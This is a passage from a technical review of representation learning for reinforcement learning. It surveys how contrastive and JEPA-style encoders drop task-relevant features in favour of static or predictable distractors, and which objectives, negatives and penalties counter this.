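| Four separate states | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.0 |
| s₀ and s₃ merged | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Merging s₀ and s₃ lowers the uncertainty about the next state by 0.35 nats whether or not the current state is known, so the state-only information stays at its maximum. But the agent can no longer tell which action leads to the reward, and its return halves. Forward information also halves, because the action predicts the next state only if the representation separates the two states.

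This failure involves no rival feature, so it is not feature suppression. Larger batches or tighter bounds would not help, because the merged representation already maximises the objective.

The inverse objective can fail in a different way. Rakelly (2022), in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, gives the example of a car at a traffic light. The car cannot change the light, so knowing the light's colour does not help infer whether the driver chose to stop or go. A representation without the colour can therefore maximise inverse information, even though the car needs the colour to drive safely.

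Rakelly and colleagues tested the objectives in catcher, a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit, and in catcher-grip, where the paddle is a gripper that has to be open. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them and trained agents on their outputs. They also trained decoders to recover object positions from these outputs. In catcher, the decoder located the fruit poorly from the inverse encoder's output, and the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower return. In catcher-grip, the decoder predicted whether the gripper was open from the state-only encoder's output with about chance accuracy, and the agent again did poorly. The forward encoder worked well in both games.

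The forward and state-only encoders used the same contrastive loss, except that the state-only version left out the action, so the missing action explains why the state-only encoder failed to capture the gripper. The evidence about the inverse objective is less direct. Rakelly and colleagues added a penalty to stop the inverse encoder from keeping the whole image, so the result shows what the objective allows an encoder to discard. An inverse model trained without the penalty may discard less.

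The researchers then replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at random at every time step. Agents using the forward encoder still played well, and the gap between them and agents using encoders trained with the two insufficient objectives widened. The researchers suggest that if an objective doesn't require an encoder to represent the fruit or the gripper, the encoder may represent background objects instead.

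Including the action in the contrastive loss also seems to matter in more varied games. In *Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning*, Mazoure, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020) trained agents on reward and a contrastive loss together in the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. On a scale where an agent trained on reward alone scores 1, their agent scored 1.48 when the loss included the action and used a fixed look-ahead, and 0.59 without the action. The version with the action did better in 14 of the 16 games. But they mention data augmentation only for that version, so the action may not be the only difference.

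### When a distractor can identify the partner

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that the choice of positive pair determines what a representation ignores. If each frame is paired with a later one, the representation keeps whatever is predictable over time. The choice of negatives also matters. The table shows which distractors can help an encoder match frames across time.

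| Distractor | Negatives from other episodes | Negatives from the same episode |
|---|---|---|
| Changes at random at every step | no help | no help |
| Stays constant within an episode | helps | no help |
| Moves predictably | helps | helps |

The clock in Boxing belongs in the last row, so drawing negatives from the same episode did not remove it as a cue. The first row applies only if the two views come from different times. CURL, a contrastive method for control, instead matches two random crops of the same frame, so both can show the same randomly placed circle. A distractor that is useless for predicting the next frame could therefore still be a shortcut for CURL.

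### Puzzle layouts that stay constant

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze, and each puzzle has its own walls. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on recorded solutions, using compact descriptions of the board instead of camera images. Each positive pair was an earlier and a later state from one solution, and the negatives came from other solutions. The encoder reached nearly perfect matching accuracy almost immediately, because the walls alone identify the puzzle. But the distances between its vectors hardly reflected how many moves separated the states, and in a two-dimensional plot the states of each solution formed a tight, isolated cluster.

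Ziarko and colleagues call the part of the state that never changes during an episode the context, C. If X is a state, X₊ a later one, and every state shows the whole context, then

I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

The ordinary contrastive loss maximises a bound on I(X; X₊), which includes all the information contributed by the walls. If all negatives have the same walls as the anchor, the loss instead bounds the left-hand side, which excludes that information.

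Ziarko and colleagues avoided having to identify the context by taking two positive pairs from each solution in a batch, which gave every anchor one negative from its own solution. An encoder that represents only the walls cannot distinguish this negative from the anchor's positive partner. Its loss therefore cannot fall below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the factor 1 − p, which scales the gradient, stays at 0.5 instead of approaching zero.

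The change raised the success rate most in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, a number puzzle that also has a fixed layout, which is what the explanation predicts. It also helped in tasks without a strictly constant context:

| Test | Negatives from other trajectories only | Some from the same trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube, average moves without search | 1,830 | 449 |
| 15-puzzle, average moves without search | 119.5 | 82.4 |
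| Rubik's Cube, share solved with a limited search | 54% | 63% |
| Robot hand, correlation of distance with time | 0.5–0.8 | over 0.9 |

A few turns leave much of a Rubik's Cube unchanged, so the unchanged parts can act as a temporary context. On the more scrambled cubes, counting the differences between two states is enough to classify pairs with 90% accuracy. Ziarko and colleagues are less sure why the robot-hand data benefited, but suggest the hand's starting position may play a similar role.

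The experiment changes how the batch is built and keeps the puzzles and architecture the same, so it is good evidence that the missing hard negatives caused the failure. It is weaker evidence about which features the encoder had lost, because Ziarko and colleagues did not probe for the positions of the boxes or the player. An encoder could keep the boxes' positions but give them little weight, and its distances would still ignore time.

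Removing the context completely, by using only negatives from the same trajectory, made performance worse. Taking more than two pairs from each trajectory also hurt performance considerably in many of the puzzles. This fits Robinson and colleagues' finding that an encoder can suppress a feature that is constant within each batch. In Sokoban, the walls are a shortcut for matching, but they also determine which moves are possible.

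The method also works on noisy images. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) used images of a pendulum with a noise pattern that stayed fixed throughout each trajectory. Drawing negatives from other trajectories organised the representation by trajectory, while drawing them from the same trajectory organised it by the pendulum's angle.

### Shapes that move predictably

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, tested moving distractors. They laid ten coloured diamonds over the images of a grid world and two first-person shooting games. The diamonds started each episode with random colours and positions, then moved along fixed paths. Without using the agent's actions, the researchers trained one encoder with a contrastive loss that matched frames from the same video, and another as part of a forward model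 that predicted the pixels of a later frame. They then froze both encoders and trained agents on their outputs.

Agents learned to play with either encoder when there were no diamonds. With diamonds, agents using the contrastive encoder failed completely, while those using the forward model's encoder still learned, though with a much lower return in the grid world. Misra and colleagues also trained decoders to turn the vectors back into images. The images from the contrastive encoder showed the diamonds but missed important parts of the scene that were preserved in the images from the forward model.

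Random changes did much less damage. When the diamonds changed colour and position randomly at every step, the forward model's agents did only slightly worse as the number of diamonds grew. The contrastive encoder performed well despite independent noise on every pixel in a shooting game, but this noise was very faint, so the test differs from the one with moving diamonds in the strength of the distraction as well as its predictability.

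To explain the difference between the two losses, Misra and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent's state s and a distractor ξ are one bit each, and both flip at every step. An observation contains both bits, l noisy copies of ξ and m − l noisy copies of s, and each copy is correct 80% of the time. The encoder can output only one bit. Whether it outputs s or ξ, the contrastive loss is the same for every l, because both bits are equally useful for recognising a true pair. For the forward model, the loss above its minimum is

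ln 2 + 0.193 l, if the encoder outputs s

ln 2 + 0.193 (m − l), if the encoder outputs ξ

With ten noisy copies, one of which belongs to the distractor, these values are 0.89 and 2.43 nats. The forward model therefore favours the agent's state until half of the copies belong to the distractor. Predicting pixels favours features that affect more pixels, while the contrastive loss does not depend on how much of the image a feature fills.

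The tie depends on the one-bit limit, since an encoder with two output bits could lower the contrastive loss by keeping both s and ξ. But the diamonds are a stronger distractor than a single bit. Ten random colours and positions are very unlikely to recur in another episode, so an encoder that represents them can separate nearly every negative from the partner. Almost no anchors would then produce a gradient towards encoding the agent's position. If the diamonds keep their colours throughout an episode, colour is also a constant context, like the walls in Sokoban. Drawing negatives from the same episode would show how much of the failure came from colour and how much from motion.

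Rakelly and colleagues got a different result from a similar test. They made the ten circles in the background of catcher bounce around the screen, and their forward encoder, also trained with a contrastive loss, still supported good play. The results may differ because their loss included the action. Another possible reason is that Misra and colleagues' bottleneck in the grid world reduced each frame to a small set of discrete codes, leaving less room to encode both the diamonds and the agent. Rakelly and colleagues warn that an encoder with limited capacity might mainly encode a more complex moving background.

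Learning from video without actions also has a more basic limit. Suppose a screen shows nine identical mazes with a figure in each, and the agent controls only one figure. The video doesn't show which one, so the representation has to encode the state of all nine mazes. If each maze has ten possible states, there are a billion combinations. Misra and colleagues used this idea to prove that learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings that include actions.

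ACRO, which learns by predicting the agent's action from two frames, gave the best results in these experiments. The diamonds do not help predict the action, so ACRO's training does not reward encoding them. But ACRO is closely related to the inverse objective, so it could also leave out things the agent needs but cannot control, such as the fruit in catcher.

### Unpredictable objects and video backgrounds

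Contrastive losses do better in comparisons with models that reconstruct every pixel. In *Mutual Information Maximization for Robust Plannable Representations*, Ding, Clavera and Abbeel (2020) introduced MIRO, which uses a contrastive loss to predict future observations from the current state and planned actions. They added a red sphere and a green cube to four simulated control tasks and moved both objects to random positions at every time step. MIRO performed as well as it had without them, and better in the task with a running cheetah. PlaNet, which reconstructs images, barely learned to balance a pole and learned the cheetah task more slowly at first.

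These objects jump at random, so they cannot help match frames across time. The experiment shows a weakness of reconstruction, which has to account for the objects wherever they appear, but it does not show that MIRO would resist a predictable distractor.

Mazoure and colleagues varied how predictable the ghosts were in a version of Ms. Pac-Man by having each ghost make a random move with probability ε. The higher ε was, the more slowly the contrastive loss fell. With ε close to 1, the model eventually ignored the ghosts' random movements, though this conclusion comes from the loss curves and not from probes. A player still needs to avoid a ghost that moves at random, so a model that ignores whatever is unpredictable can discard important features along with harmless noise.

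Conversely, a predictable feature that looks irrelevant may become useful. In another experiment, only one of the four ghosts was dangerous, and the dangerous ghost changed every 5,000 episodes. An agent trained on reward alone learned to ignore the harmless ghosts and had to start again after each change. The agent with the contrastive loss adapted faster each time, which Mazoure and colleagues think is because it had encoded all the ghosts. Adding an almost deterministic pattern of changing pixels to the walls did not remove this advantage, so even a predictable distractor need not be harmful.

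Li (2026) tested more demanding backgrounds in *Contrastive World Models*, using coloured balls that bounced off the edges of the frame and full-colour videos of real scenes. Li compared three ways to train a world model, which predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. Dreamer reconstructs the image. Li's method uses the current state and a sequence of actions to pick out the patches of a future frame from among negatives. Momentum prediction, which is similar to BYOL, uses no negatives. Li trained each model on three simulated robot tasks with three random seeds.

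| Background | Contrastive patches | Dreamer | Momentum prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | similar final return | similar final return | similar final return |
| Bouncing balls | equal to or better than Dreamer on two tasks | much lower return on the cheetah task | almost no learning |
| Videos | best on all three tasks | little progress | close to random play |

Consecutive video frames resemble each other, and the negatives in Li's loss come from other sequences, so the model could have used the background as a shortcut. Li suggests that the patches prevented this, because the state has to predict many parts of the image at once. ST-DIM may have benefited in Boxing for the same reason. But Li's study did not test a contrastive model that matches whole frames, so it cannot show whether the patches or the negatives made the difference.

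Training on rewards may also have helped. The models of Li, Ding and colleagues, and Mazoure and colleagues all learn from rewards as well as from the contrastive loss, and the reward signal directly favors keeping features that matter for the task. Misra and colleagues trained their encoders without rewards. Reward prediction is not enough on its own, since Li's momentum model also used it and still failed, but it could explain why predictable backgrounds did less harm in the studies that used rewards than the diamonds did.

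*INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) takes negatives both from other moments of the same sequence and from other sequences, so that recognising the background video is not enough to identify the positive. This reduces the shortcut but does not remove it, because a moving background can still reveal which moment comes next.

### Tracing a lower return to missing features

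Whether a distractor does harm depends on more than how predictable it is. Distractors that changed randomly did little damage when contrastive models matched frames across time and their objective required encoding the information the agent needed. Constant and predictably moving distractors acted as shortcuts when they could distinguish the positive from nearly all the negatives and the encoder learned without actions or rewards. Some encoders trained with actions, rewards or patches kept the information the agent needed despite a predictable background, but no study varied all three separately.

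The best evidence that missing features lower the return comes from catcher-grip, where Rakelly and colleagues measured both the return and the decoder's error for the same frozen encoder. The encoder lacked the feature the agent needed to catch the fruit. However, when they trained agents to predict the best achievable return for each action, the average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient representations, even though the insufficient ones led to worse play. They suspect that small errors in a few important states can change what the agent does.

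The decoded images of Misra and colleagues also connect failure to missing features, but they are only examples and do not measure each feature. In 96 short training runs on each of three puzzles, Ziarko and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between the time-order score and the success rate. Those runs varied the network's size and the distance formula, so they show that the score is a useful indicator of success, but not that the walls suppressed any particular feature.

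Ding and colleagues report only returns, as does Li, so it is unclear whether Dreamer and PlaNet lost the robot's pose or kept it in a form that was hard to use. In Boxing, a linear probe could likewise recover little from the representations of reward-trained agents. A direct test would add the suspected missing feature to the frozen vectors and retrain the agent. If the gripper's state was all the agent lacked in catcher-grip, an agent that also received the true state should play about as well as one with the forward encoder.

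## Experiments with models that predict their own next representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to predict the representation of its next observation instead of the pixels. Many of these models use no negatives, and their loss is a squared error, which has no ln N ceiling. If their encoders also lose features when an easier one is available, negatives and loose bounds can't be the only causes of feature suppression. In preliminary tests, planted bits had already harmed BYOL, which also uses no negatives.

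### Prediction error plus a penalty against collapse

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the JEPA objective as

L = E‖g(f(Xₜ)) − f(Xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(f(Xₜ))

Here Xₜ is the observation at time t, f is the encoder, and g is a second network, the predictor. In many versions the predictor also receives the agent's action. Total collapse would minimize the prediction error, so the loss includes a penalty R, with weight λ, to prevent it. In VICReg, R penalizes outputs that vary by less than a minimum amount across the batch or are correlated with each other. SIGReg, a newer penalty, projects the vectors onto random directions and tests whether each projection follows a normal distribution.

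A background that stays constant within a video but differs between videos can minimize both terms of the loss. Suppose the encoder copies independent, normally distributed background values into its outputs, and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The next frame has the same background, so the prediction error is zero. The outputs vary between videos and are uncorrelated, so the penalty is also at its minimum. The total loss is therefore as low as possible, even though the outputs contain no information about what moves.

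### A moving dot on a fixed background

Sobal and colleagues (2022) gave this construction in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* and tested whether training leads to it. They generated a million sequences of 17 small frames in which a dot moves around a square, with the dot's displacement as the action at each step. They placed either random pixels or photographs behind the dot. In one condition the background changed at every frame, and in the other it stayed fixed within each sequence but differed between sequences.

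The experiments compared two kinds of JEPA with a model that reconstructs the pixels and an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from the representations of two consecutive frames. One JEPA used VICReg and no negatives. The other used InfoNCE, with the predicted and actual representations of a frame as the positive pair and frames from other sequences as negatives. Each model predicted later representations from the first frame and the actions, and a linear probe had to recover the dot's position at all 17 steps from those predictions alone.

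Every method located the dot when there was no background or when the background changed at every frame. Both JEPAs failed when the background was fixed. Reconstruction worked until the brightest background pixels were 1.5 times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics worked at every brightness level. Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each type and level of noise and repeated the best one with three seeds, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

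The VICReg version helps isolate the cause of the failure. It has no negatives, no choice among candidates and no ceiling on a mutual information bound, so none of these is necessary. Its loss also lacks the factor 1 − p, through which gradient starvation would act in InfoNCE. The explanation that applies directly to both methods is that an encoder can reach the lowest loss without encoding the feature. Negatives and loose bounds could still worsen the failure in contrastive learning.

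Sobal and colleagues found a similar drop when they replaced the fixed background of random pixels with a single stationary dot. The background contains hundreds of independent values, but the dot has only two coordinates, which suggests that the drop doesn't occur just because the background fills the vector's capacity. In a further test, they used three dots in separate colour channels, where the actions controlled one, another moved at random, and the third stayed still. The table gives the probe's error as a fraction of the square's side.

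| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs capture only the stationary dot. That describes the VICReg version well, since it did worse on the controlled dot than an untrained network, but the InfoNCE encoder seems to have also kept the starting positions of both moving dots. The InfoNCE version's error on the random dot is close to 0.180, the best that even a network trained on the true positions could do, because the first frame shows only where this dot starts. Its error on the controlled dot is just as large, although the actions determine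 where that dot goes, so the predictor seems to have failed to apply the actions.

Inverse dynamics did not capture the stationary dot, as Rakelly and colleagues' analysis would predict, because a dot that never moves does not help to infer the action. Only reconstruction captured both the controlled and the stationary dot.

### The scoreboard in Pong

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case that closely resembles the clock in Boxing. They built a synthetic version of Pong in which the actions move two bats, a ball flies between them, and the score changes only when a player misses. They trained LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA that uses SIGReg, on sequences of four frames. They deliberately made its vectors far larger than necessary, with 192 numbers when six are enough to describe the positions and scores in a frame.

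They used a flexible non-linear probe. An error of 1 means that it did no better than guessing the average, and 0 is perfect.

| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned penalty | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

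With its default settings, LeWorldModel encoded the score almost perfectly but did not encode the ball. An introductory figure in the paper indicates that it encoded the bats as well, but the measured error shows that it did not. MotionJEPA, the researchers' own method, must also predict an encoding of the difference between consecutive frames, and it encoded all three features.

The untrained encoder already represented the ball, so training removed that information. Karmann and colleagues observed the same effect during training on a second game, Dino, in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. A probe they trained alongside the encoder located the dinosaur with an error of about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, but by 20,000 steps the error had climbed back to 1.0. This change was not visible in the training loss. Gradient starvation explains why a network may never learn a feature, but here training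 erased information the encoder already had.

The result in Pong also depends on the settings. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.09 to 100 brought back the bats and most of the information about the ball. The same tuning helped much less in the other games. The tuned model still missed the cactus in Dino (0.990) and the moving bars in a golf game (1.001). A stronger penalty can therefore be enough in a simple game, but it doesn't always work.

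Karmann and colleagues then tested planning in four control tasks. The wood texture behind each scene stayed the same within an episode but varied between episodes. LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of trials on average, compared with 77.2% for a version with inverse dynamics and 81.8% for MotionJEPA. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) also compares two versions of a task in which a robot moves a cube, identical except that one has a different background in each episode. With the varying backgrounds, LeWorldModel's vectors clustered by background, much as the vectors in Sokoban had clustered by puzzle, and its planning became significantly worse.

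### Why the penalty leaves the shortcut open

The construction by Sobal and colleagues covers VICReg and normally distributed noise. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *H-JEPA*. They divide the content of a video into a background that is constant within an episode, a foreground that the agent's actions affect, and distractors that move unpredictably. Their proof covers every penalty that depends only on the distribution of single-frame vectors, not their order in time, including VICReg and SIGReg. If backgrounds vary continuously between episodes, an encoder can map the background to a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then map that number to a vector with whatever distribution the penalty requires. The vector is constant within an episode, so the prediction error is zero.

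Zhang and colleagues remark that nothing in their analysis separates a predictably moving distractor, such as a clock, from the background. On this theory, the clock in Boxing could be a shortcut for a JEPA too, even though it changes and so isn't background in this sense.

A second theorem states that the best possible predictor has zero error exactly when the current vector and the action determine the next vector. A fixed background meets this condition, and so does a robot arm that moves exactly as commanded. Noise that changes at every frame does not, which explains why Sobal and colleagues' models ignored it. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the background to the arm, and Zhang and colleagues say that the choice between them must depend on training.

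The controlled dot and the bats in Pong, from the earlier results, are features of this kind. Their current position and the action determine their next position, and the predictor received the action. Unpredictability therefore does not explain why the encoders lost them.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene, lighting and objects change from episode to episode. In 15 runs with five penalty weights, the predictor came to ignore the actions. Higher weights delayed this but did not prevent it. Replacing an episode's actions with those of another episode changed the predictions by less than 5%. They also scored each planned arm movement by how closely it followed a human operator's, with 100% for an exact match and 0% for an arm that stays still. At the highest weight, the plans at the end of training scored −81%.

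Their remedy adds an inverse dynamics term to the loss:

L_inv = (1/d) E‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

Here zₜ is the representation at time t, aₜ is the action, d is the number of dimensions of the action, and h is a small network that infers the action from two consecutive representations. If the representations are constant within an episode, the best h can do is guess an average action for that scene. If the actions are also scaled to a variance of 1 and unrelated to the scene, L_inv is at least 1. With a weight of 50, this term adds at least 50 to the loss when the model encodes only the background, while the other two terms add nothing. Models with this term scored 30.7%.

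A grid of 16 further runs showed that this failure is different from total collapse. Without SIGReg, the vectors used between 1 and 14 of their 384 dimensions, and the plans did worse than not moving, even with the inverse dynamics term. With SIGReg but no inverse dynamics term, the vectors used many dimensions, but the plans still scored close to zero. Planning worked only with both SIGReg and the inverse dynamics term. Preventing collapse keeps the vectors varied, but that variation can all come from the scenery.

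Rewarding any difference between consecutive representations was not enough for good planning either. Zhang and colleagues found that with this reward the predictor no longer ignored the actions, but none of the models planned clearly better than an arm that stays still. The encoder apparently has to represent the changes that matter for planning.

### How training could shrink the moving part

If a fixed background and a controllable object can both give zero prediction error, something in the course of training must favour the background. Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, describe how this could happen. They split the representation into a static part S and a part D that changes with the actions:

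Zₜ = αₛS + α_dDₜ

If the predictor merely copies its input, its error is

α_d² E‖Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ‖²

Halving α_d cuts this error by three quarters, even if the predictor learns nothing about motion. The static part alone can satisfy the penalty against collapse, so α_d can shrink to zero.

The argument assumes that the predictor simply copies the current representation. A predictor that has learned what the actions do would not make the resulting error, so the pressure to shrink the moving part should be strongest early in training, before the predictor has learned this. This could explain how an encoder loses a feature that a well-trained predictor could easily have predicted.

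Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in a model that learns to control a robot while it predicts future frames. They took the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as BYOL does, to prevent collapse. This raised the effective number of dimensions from about 1 to 77, but the share of the vectors' variance that came from change over time fell quickly during training. They measured this decline only with the slowly updated copy. Their claim that Gaussian penalties such as SIGReg allow the same shortcut rests on the argument about the static part, though the DROID runs support it.

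Information can remain in a representation even when its share of the variance falls. A linear probe of the same model still explained 89% of the variance in the robot hand's velocity on a standard set of tasks and 76% on a version with altered scenes. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that velocity is a stricter test than position, because position probes can score well even when velocity is not recoverable. Two changes that gave more weight to motion in the prediction loss raised the 76% to 78%, and success in the altered scenes rose from 30.4% to 36.9%. This loss of information is much milder than in Pong or on DROID, possibly because the model also learned from demonstrated actions, which it could not reproduce without information about movement.

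### Predictive Closure and the traffic light

Sobal et al. and Karmann et al. both describe JEPAs as biased towards slow features, meaning features that change little between time steps. In this account, whether a JEPA favours a feature depends on that feature's own behaviour. Levy et al. argue that a JEPA selects features as a set, so a feature can be selected because it helps to predict others.

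Let S be a set of features and Yₜ(S) their values at time t. A set is feasible if an encoder can represent it and its values have exactly the entropy that the penalty imposes on the vectors. Levy and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include normally distributed prediction errors, that an ideally trained encoder represents the feasible set with the largest value of

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

The proof relies on the penalty fixing the distribution of the vectors, which keeps their total entropy constant. Lower prediction error then means less uncertainty about the next vector given the current one, and therefore more mutual information between the two. The theory uses no negatives and has no ceiling that depends on the batch.

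The same choice minimises the sum

H(Yₜ₊₁(S) | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁(S) | Yₜ(S))

The entropy term is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains when the whole current observation is known. The information term is what the omitted parts of the observation could have added to the prediction. Suppose a traffic light changes at random and a cyclist rides or stops according to its colour. Keeping the light increases the entropy term because its next colour is unpredictable, but dropping it while keeping the cyclist increases the information term because the light's current colour would have helped to predict what the cyclist does. Judging the light only by its own predictability would always mean dropping it.

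Levy and colleagues tested this with collages of two photographs and a small red or green light. At each step, one photograph was replaced. With probability q, the light's colour determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always a coin toss, so encoding it added 0.69 nats of uncertainty at every q. The current colour's contribution to predicting the photographs rose from zero at q = 0 to 0.13 nats at q = 0.5 and 0.69 nats at q = 1. The model's representation had only three numbers, so encoding one feature left less room for the others. Probes recovered the light better as q increased, although its next colour never became easier to predict.

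In another test, the collage held two pairs of photographs, and each photograph could be copied to its partner's place in the next frame. The average chance of copying was 80% in one pair. When Levy and colleagues raised it from 75% to 95% in the other, the encoder switched from representing the unchanged pair better to representing the altered pair better in all three runs. The unchanged pair had not become harder to predict, so the switch must have depended on competition between the pairs. Enlarging the altered group from 2 to 16 photographs made its members harder to recover, as the theory predicts for a set too large to fit. But the size and layout of the photographs also changed, which may have made them harder to recognise.

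Another result only partly matched the theory. When the predictor received one photograph directly, the encoder usually represented that photograph's partner better, as expected. It also represented one photograph in the other pair better and one worse. Levy and colleagues say their theory does not explain this second effect.

When features evolve independently, the two accounts mostly agree. A fixed background can be predicted perfectly from its current state, and a score that rarely changes can be predicted almost perfectly. Levy and colleagues use this to explain the results of Sobal and colleagues and the Pong scoreboard. The explanation works for the changing background, which adds its full entropy to the sum. It works less well for the fixed background, because under Levy and colleagues' extension for predictors that receive extra information, such as actions, the controlled dot is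 also fully predictable, so neither adds anything to the sum. Their proof also assumes that the vector is too small for all the features. It is unclear whether this holds in Pong, where six numbers describe the positions and scores but SIGReg requires all 192 outputs to vary independently.

### One ball that moves by itself and one that obeys the actions

An experiment with no competing static feature is a harder test of both accounts. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWorldModel on scenes with two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, and a red ball moves only when the agent's actions push it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

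To find out what the vectors encoded, Zhu and colleagues measured how well the distance between two frames' vectors tracked the distance between a ball's positions in those frames. They used a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and almost exactly zero for the red one. Replacing SIGReg with a newer penalty, VISReg, gave the same pattern. When planning four steps ahead, the agent reached the target in 1.1% of trials.

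The white ball moves continually, so a preference for static features does not explain this failure. The slow-feature account makes no clear prediction unless the speeds of both balls are known. Levy and colleagues suggested that a JEPA that receives actions would favour features the agent can affect, but they had tested this only with a photograph in place of the action. This result is evidence against their suggestion, as are the lost bats in Pong and the lost dot on a fixed background.

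As in Sokoban, the encoder may have kept the red ball's position but given it too little weight to affect distances. That would still ruin planning, because the planner chooses actions by the distance to the goal's vector. Zhu and colleagues then added a small network that had to recover both balls' positions from the representation during training. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43, and planning success rose to 92.4%. The same encoder architecture could therefore represent both balls when the loss required it. With six self-moving balls, however, the ordinary model tracked neither those balls nor the red one, so it does not always favour objects that move by themselves.

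The two-ball result may arise because the predictor can extrapolate the white ball's path from earlier frames, but has to learn what the actions do before it can predict the red ball. Until then, the encoder can lower the loss by shrinking the red ball's part of the vector, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Freezing the encoder until the predictor has learned to use the actions would test this. If the encoder, once unfrozen, still represented the red ball at the end of training, the order of learning would be the cause.

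## What attempts to prevent shortcuts show about their cause

An attempt to prevent shortcuts can test what causes them, because it changes one part of training and leaves the rest alone. If an encoder misses a feature because its negatives are too easy, harder negatives should make it learn the feature without any new loss. If it misses the feature because the loss can be minimized without it, training needs an extra term that penalizes the omission. If the cause is the order in which features are learned, the encoder's starting weights should matter even when the loss and the negatives stay the same.

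### Erasing the easiest cue from the image

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020), Minderer and colleagues assume that the cues a network exploits first are also the easiest to destroy. They place a second network, called a lens, in front of the encoder. The lens learns to make the small changes to each image that most reduce the encoder's performance on its training task, and the encoder learns from the altered images. Such changes can remove a watermark or a colour fringe but are unlikely to hide a dog.

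The lens improved the representations that encoders learned from ImageNet photographs through older training tasks, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. This suggests that easy cues had kept the encoders from learning other features, but all three explanations of suppression predict this result.

The lens did not improve SimCLR's results on ImageNet, though it helped on other tasks. SimCLR's colour distortion and blurring may already damage most of the cues that the lens would remove. Training with the lens also requires more computation, because the lens has to process every image.

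### Harder negatives and lower temperatures

Robinson and colleagues tested whether a harder matching task makes an encoder learn more features. Each image in their main dataset, Trifeature, shows a single object whose shape, colour and texture are each chosen independently from ten options. Colour is the easy feature, since a linear probe can predict it well even from the output of an untrained encoder.

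Across 33 SimCLR encoders trained with different settings, a lower InfoNCE loss was associated with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit showed a similar pattern, in which a lower loss was associated with fewer errors on the digit and more on the photographed object.

The researchers then made the matching harder in two ways. They lowered the temperature, which gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the anchor, and they used hard negative sampling, which draws such negatives more often as a parameter β increases. At a high temperature or a low β, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Lowering the temperature or raising β improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

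The same architecture could learn shape from the same images, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why it had ignored shape before. Hard negatives tend to share the features the encoder already uses, and Robinson and colleagues found that an encoder suppresses features held constant within a batch. They attribute the trade-off to this suppression.

The trade-off may not be general. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, also trained SimCLR on Trifeature, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Probe accuracy on colour was 100% at all three, while accuracy on shape was 66%, 81% and 44% respectively. On photographs of faces, the lowest temperature gave the best results for hair colour, smiling and gender. Colour may suffer only at very low temperatures, such as the 0.05 that Robinson and colleagues used in some tests.

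### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues developed implicit feature modification to help an encoder learn one feature without losing another. The method alters the vectors in a batch to weaken whatever the encoder is using to match them. It shifts each candidate's vector adversarially, by at most ε, to raise the InfoNCE loss as much as possible.

The best move has a simple form. For a negative, the loss rises fastest if its vector moves towards the anchor's vector v, and for the partner, if its vector moves directly away from v. These directions don't depend on the other candidates, so the adversary always moves the full distance ε. Because v has length one, this raises each negative's inner product with the anchor by ε and lowers the partner's by ε. After division by the temperature τ, the loss becomes

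L_ε = −ln [ exp(s₊ − ε/τ) / (exp(s₊ − ε/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + ε/τ)) ]

where the sum is over the negatives. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The change takes two lines of code and adds no computational overhead.

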